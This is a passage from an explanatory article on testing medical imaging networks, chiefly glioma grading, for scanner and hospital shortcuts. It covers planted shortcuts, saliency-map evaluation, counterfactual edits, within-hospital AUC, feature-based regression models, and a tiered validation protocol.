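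A positive result also shows only that a cue is available, not that a network relies on it. Asare's fully trained networks, for example, made little use of the available cue. If the result is negative, the background is less of a concern, but there could still be scanner traces within the tumour.

### Planting a shortcut

Planting a shortcut tests the saliency method. The developer adds a mark to the training scans of one class, trains a network until it relies on the mark, and checks whether the maps reveal this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance with a score:

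$$S=P\big(\text{class } j \text{ with the mark}\;\big|\;\text{another class without the mark}\big)$$

Here *j* is the class that had the mark in training. If adding the mark changes 90 of 100 non-*j* outputs to *j*, the score is 0.90. They called a network "spurious" if it had a score above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

One task was to estimate age group from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on all the images of children before puberty. An ideal map for the spurious network, which relies on the tag, would highlight only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between pairs of maps, where about 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

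| Method | Spurious network's map and the ideal map | Normal network's map and the ideal map | Maps of both networks, no tag in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also, less strongly, when the network ignored it, so a bright tag was weak evidence of a shortcut. On images without the tag, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for the network that relied on the tag and the normal one. The other methods gave different maps for the two networks, but a developer would not have a normal network for comparison. When the planted signal was a blurred background, no method reliably revealed it.

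The group also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend networks that identify dog breeds. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for networks that relied on shortcuts was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad made participants less confident but did not lead them to reject these networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

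A scanner shortcut is probably a greater risk for glioma networks than a visible tag. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) planted one without altering any images, by selecting breast MRI patients so that field strength, which differs between scanners, matched the label. Networks trained to recognise slices with a tumour were 99% accurate on validation patients selected in the same way but 52% to 55% accurate on randomly chosen patients. Networks trained on random selections reached 77% to 82%. The researchers could see no difference between images from the two types of scanner.

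Not every association became such a strong shortcut. Test accuracy was still 71% to 72% when Won and colleagues linked the label to ethnicity, and 74% to 77% when they linked it to type of surgery.

A glioma group could select patients by scanner in the same way and measure the overlap between maps and tumour masks. If overlap were as high as in an ordinary network, the group would know that overlap can't reveal this type of shortcut in its scans. The group should also vary how closely the scanner matches the grade, since real associations are rarely perfect. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varies the match between shortcut and label in this way, using noise and small squares planted in skin images and chest X-rays. Finding a planted shortcut doesn't guarantee that the same method would find a fainter or unexpected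 one.

### Editing one sign

Removing the whole tumour cannot show whether a network used its size or its enhancement. To separate these, a developer can edit one sign and leave the rest of the scan unchanged. A basic edit of the enhancing rim does not even need a generative model:

$$x'_{\text{T1c}}(p)=x_{\text{T1c}}(p)-\lambda\,\big(x_{\text{T1c}}(p)-x_{\text{T1}}(p)\big)$$

After putting T1 and T1c on the same brightness scale, the program moves the T1c brightness of every rim voxel towards its T1 brightness by a fraction λ. At λ = 0 the scan is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the enhancement is gone. A rim voxel with a brightness of 3 on T1c and 1 on T1 has a brightness of 2 at λ = 0.5.

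If the network uses enhancement, the HGG score should fall as λ rises, and it should fall less when the developer darkens an equal volume of healthy tissue by the same amount. If the network measures only the tumour's outer size, the score should hardly change. An unchanged score would contradict a claim that the network relies on enhancement, but it would not prove a shortcut, because the network might use necrosis or oedema instead.

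Generative models can make more natural edits, such as filling in the necrotic core or shrinking the tumour. *A Biophysically-Conditioned Generative Framework for 3D Brain Tumor MRI Synthesis* (2025) describes one model that can generate either healthy tissue or tumour, although some of its results are much worse than average. *RoentMod* (2025) edits chest X-rays to find shortcuts and to correct them.

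The main weakness is that an edit may change more than intended. In the BraTS comparison in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, added tumours were often too small or in the wrong place, and some large image models altered tissue unrelated to the tumour. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) evaluates edits of 560 brain images from a lower-grade glioma dataset by whether the network's output changes and whether the edited image resembles the original. An edit could meet both criteria and still be useless for checking the network against radiological knowledge, for example if it added a faint pattern that no radiologist would recognise as a tumour sign.

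Experts can check what an image edit changed. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists recorded which named features they saw in 32 pairs of original and edited tissue images, and the researchers measured how well the pathologists agreed. For gliomas, neuroradiologists could do the same with enhancement, necrosis, oedema and mass effect. The developer would then keep only the edits that changed the intended sign.

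### Predicting the hospital

To check for hospital or scanner shortcuts, a developer can train a simple classifier to predict a scan's source from a network's internal features. Asare did this for six networks, using 860 tumour images from two collections. The classifiers were 82.3% to 86.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always naming the larger collection, so all six networks retained some information about the source.

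A network can retain this information without using it to classify tumours. The collections may also contain different mixes of tumours, which would make the source predictable from legitimate features. However, the external test gives some reason for concern. MedSigLIP-448, whose features best predicted the source, fell from 95.4% accuracy to 77.6% on new data, while ViT-L/16, whose features predicted it worst, had the highest accuracy on the new data, at 95.0%. The other four networks fit this pattern less well, and with only six networks it could be due to chance.

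A cheaper test uses outputs that the developer already has. An ordinary AUC includes HGG–LGG pairs from different hospitals. Restricting it to pairs from the same hospital removes any benefit from recognising the hospital:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_h \text{correctly ranked HGG–LGG pairs in hospital } h}{\sum_h \text{all HGG–LGG pairs in hospital } h}$$

In the four cohorts of Andrianos and colleagues, a program given only each patient's cohort could reach an ordinary AUC of about 0.73, but its within-cohort AUC would be 0.5. In about a third of the pairs (105,287 of 332,384), both patients come from the same cohort, which is plenty for calculating the within-cohort AUC. The test can still miss a shortcut within a hospital, for example if patients with suspected glioblastoma usually go to a particular scanner.

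The most direct test uses new hospitals that each contribute both grades. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable volumetric deep learning from contrast-enhanced T1-weighted MRI for preoperative IDH prediction*, show how much a new hospital can change the picture. They trained networks to predict IDH status from T1c scans at one hospital and tested them there and at a second:

| Input | AUC, same hospital (65 patients) | AUC, second hospital (138 patients) |
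|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.951 | 0.788 |
| Tumour only | 0.795 | 0.929 |

The whole-image network may have learned cues outside the tumour that worked only at the first hospital. But the difference at the first hospital was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The group also chose each network's final classifier by its AUC at the second hospital, so the results there are probably too favourable.

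An external dataset must also be independent of the development data. Asare screened a dataset that supposedly came from a hospital in Bangladesh and found that 72% of its images were near-duplicates of images in the development collection.

### Models built on named signs

Instead of testing what a network has learned, a developer can build a model whose inputs are the signs themselves. Zheng and colleagues did this for comparison. Two readers scored each scan with VASARI, a standard list of visible glioma features, and a program selected the most useful ones for a logistic regression:

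$$p=\sigma\Big(\beta_0+\beta_{\text{age}}\cdot\text{age}+\sum_j\beta_j v_j\Big)$$

The final model used age and five features *v*: location, strength of enhancement, proportion of non-enhancing tumour, thickness of the enhancing margin, and whether non-enhancing tumour crosses the midline. A doctor can check each score against the scan and use the coefficients β to see how much it contributes. The model has no other inputs, so saliency maps are unnecessary.

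At the second hospital, the regression had an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.929 for the tumour-only network. The true difference may be smaller than this gap of about 0.15, because the network benefited from the choice of classifier and the regression treated the code numbers for tumour location as quantities. At the first hospital, the regression had an AUC of 0.793 in cross-validation, almost the same as the network's 0.795 on its smaller test set. These figures are for IDH status, so the gap may not be the same for grade.

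When a model's inputs are named features, a developer can also test a sign by deleting its measurements. In *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs* (2025), the language model GPT-5 predicted tumour type from a file of measured features. Without the T2-FLAIR mismatch measurements, its recall for glioblastoma fell from 87% to 69%, but its recall for each of the two IDH-mutant types rose to 92%. The geometric mean of the three rates was about 0.84, compared with 0.83 when all the features were included. The mismatch measurements had therefore shifted predictions towards glioblastoma without improving this average.

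Such models are still only as reliable as the signs they use, and age can improve their predictions while giving the doctor no information about the tumour. Readers also have to score every scan, although in Zheng and colleagues' study they agreed closely (κ of 0.91 to 0.99).

### What device regulators' staff propose

Reporting frameworks include some of these tests, but mainly to evaluate the explanation method. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a scorecard with four criteria: consistency under small changes to the image, plausibility, fidelity (its term for faithfulness) and usefulness to doctors. The fidelity tests include randomising the network's weights and deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest. The scorecard sets no pass marks.

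Lago and colleagues recommend testing plausibility before fidelity and involving doctors only if an explanation passes both, but this order can make shortcuts harder to find. They acknowledge that a faithful map of a flawed network may highlight patient information in the background and so have low plausibility. A developer might then discard that map as a poor explanation without learning that the network is at fault. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

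### A protocol for one grading network

Suppose a developer has a 3D network that grades whole-brain scans with four sequences. Its training and test patients come from five hospitals, and its test AUC is 0.92. Before starting, the developer removes duplicate scans, makes sure that no patient is in both sets, and trains the network several times to see how much the AUC varies by chance. That variation helps to set the limits for each test in advance. The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

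| Test | Cost | Result that would count against the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculate the AUC within hospitals | No new runs | It is far below 0.92 |
| 2. Predict grade from scanner and brightness statistics, and hospital from the network's features | Simple classifiers | The scanner and brightness model grades almost as well as the network |
| 3. Fill the tumour with average brain brightness, then fill an equal healthy region instead | Two runs per scan | The AUC without the tumour is clearly above that of a classifier given only the mask, or filling healthy tissue lowers it as much |
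| 4. Remove enhancement from T1c in steps | About five runs per scan | The HGG score does not fall, or falls equally when healthy tissue is darkened |
| 5. Train on scans with the tumour cut out | Several training runs | The AUC stays near 0.92, and age and mass effect do not explain it |
| 6. Replace the tumour with healthy tissue on all four sequences | A new generative model and radiologists' time | The AUC stays well above 0.5, and mass effect does not explain it |
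| 7. Test at new hospitals that each have both grades | Months of data collection | The AUC within the new hospitals is clearly lower |

Failing test 4 counts against the network only if the developer claims that the network uses enhancement. Planting a shortcut is a separate step, needed only if the developer is relying on saliency maps. If the maps miss the shortcut, that counts against the saliency method, not the network.

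Suppose the AUC within hospitals is 0.90, filling the tumour lowers it to 0.72, and a classifier given only the mask reaches 0.71. The network may be grading the filled scans by the size of the filled region, so test 3 gives no sign of a shortcut outside the tumour. But if removing the enhancement leaves the HGG scores unchanged, the network could be relying on size in the original scans too. The developer should then check the network's accuracy on small glioblastomas before running the last two tests.

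If the AUC within hospitals were only 0.60, the network would probably be recognising hospitals. The developer should then stop after the first test, collect a better mix of grades from each hospital and retrain the network.
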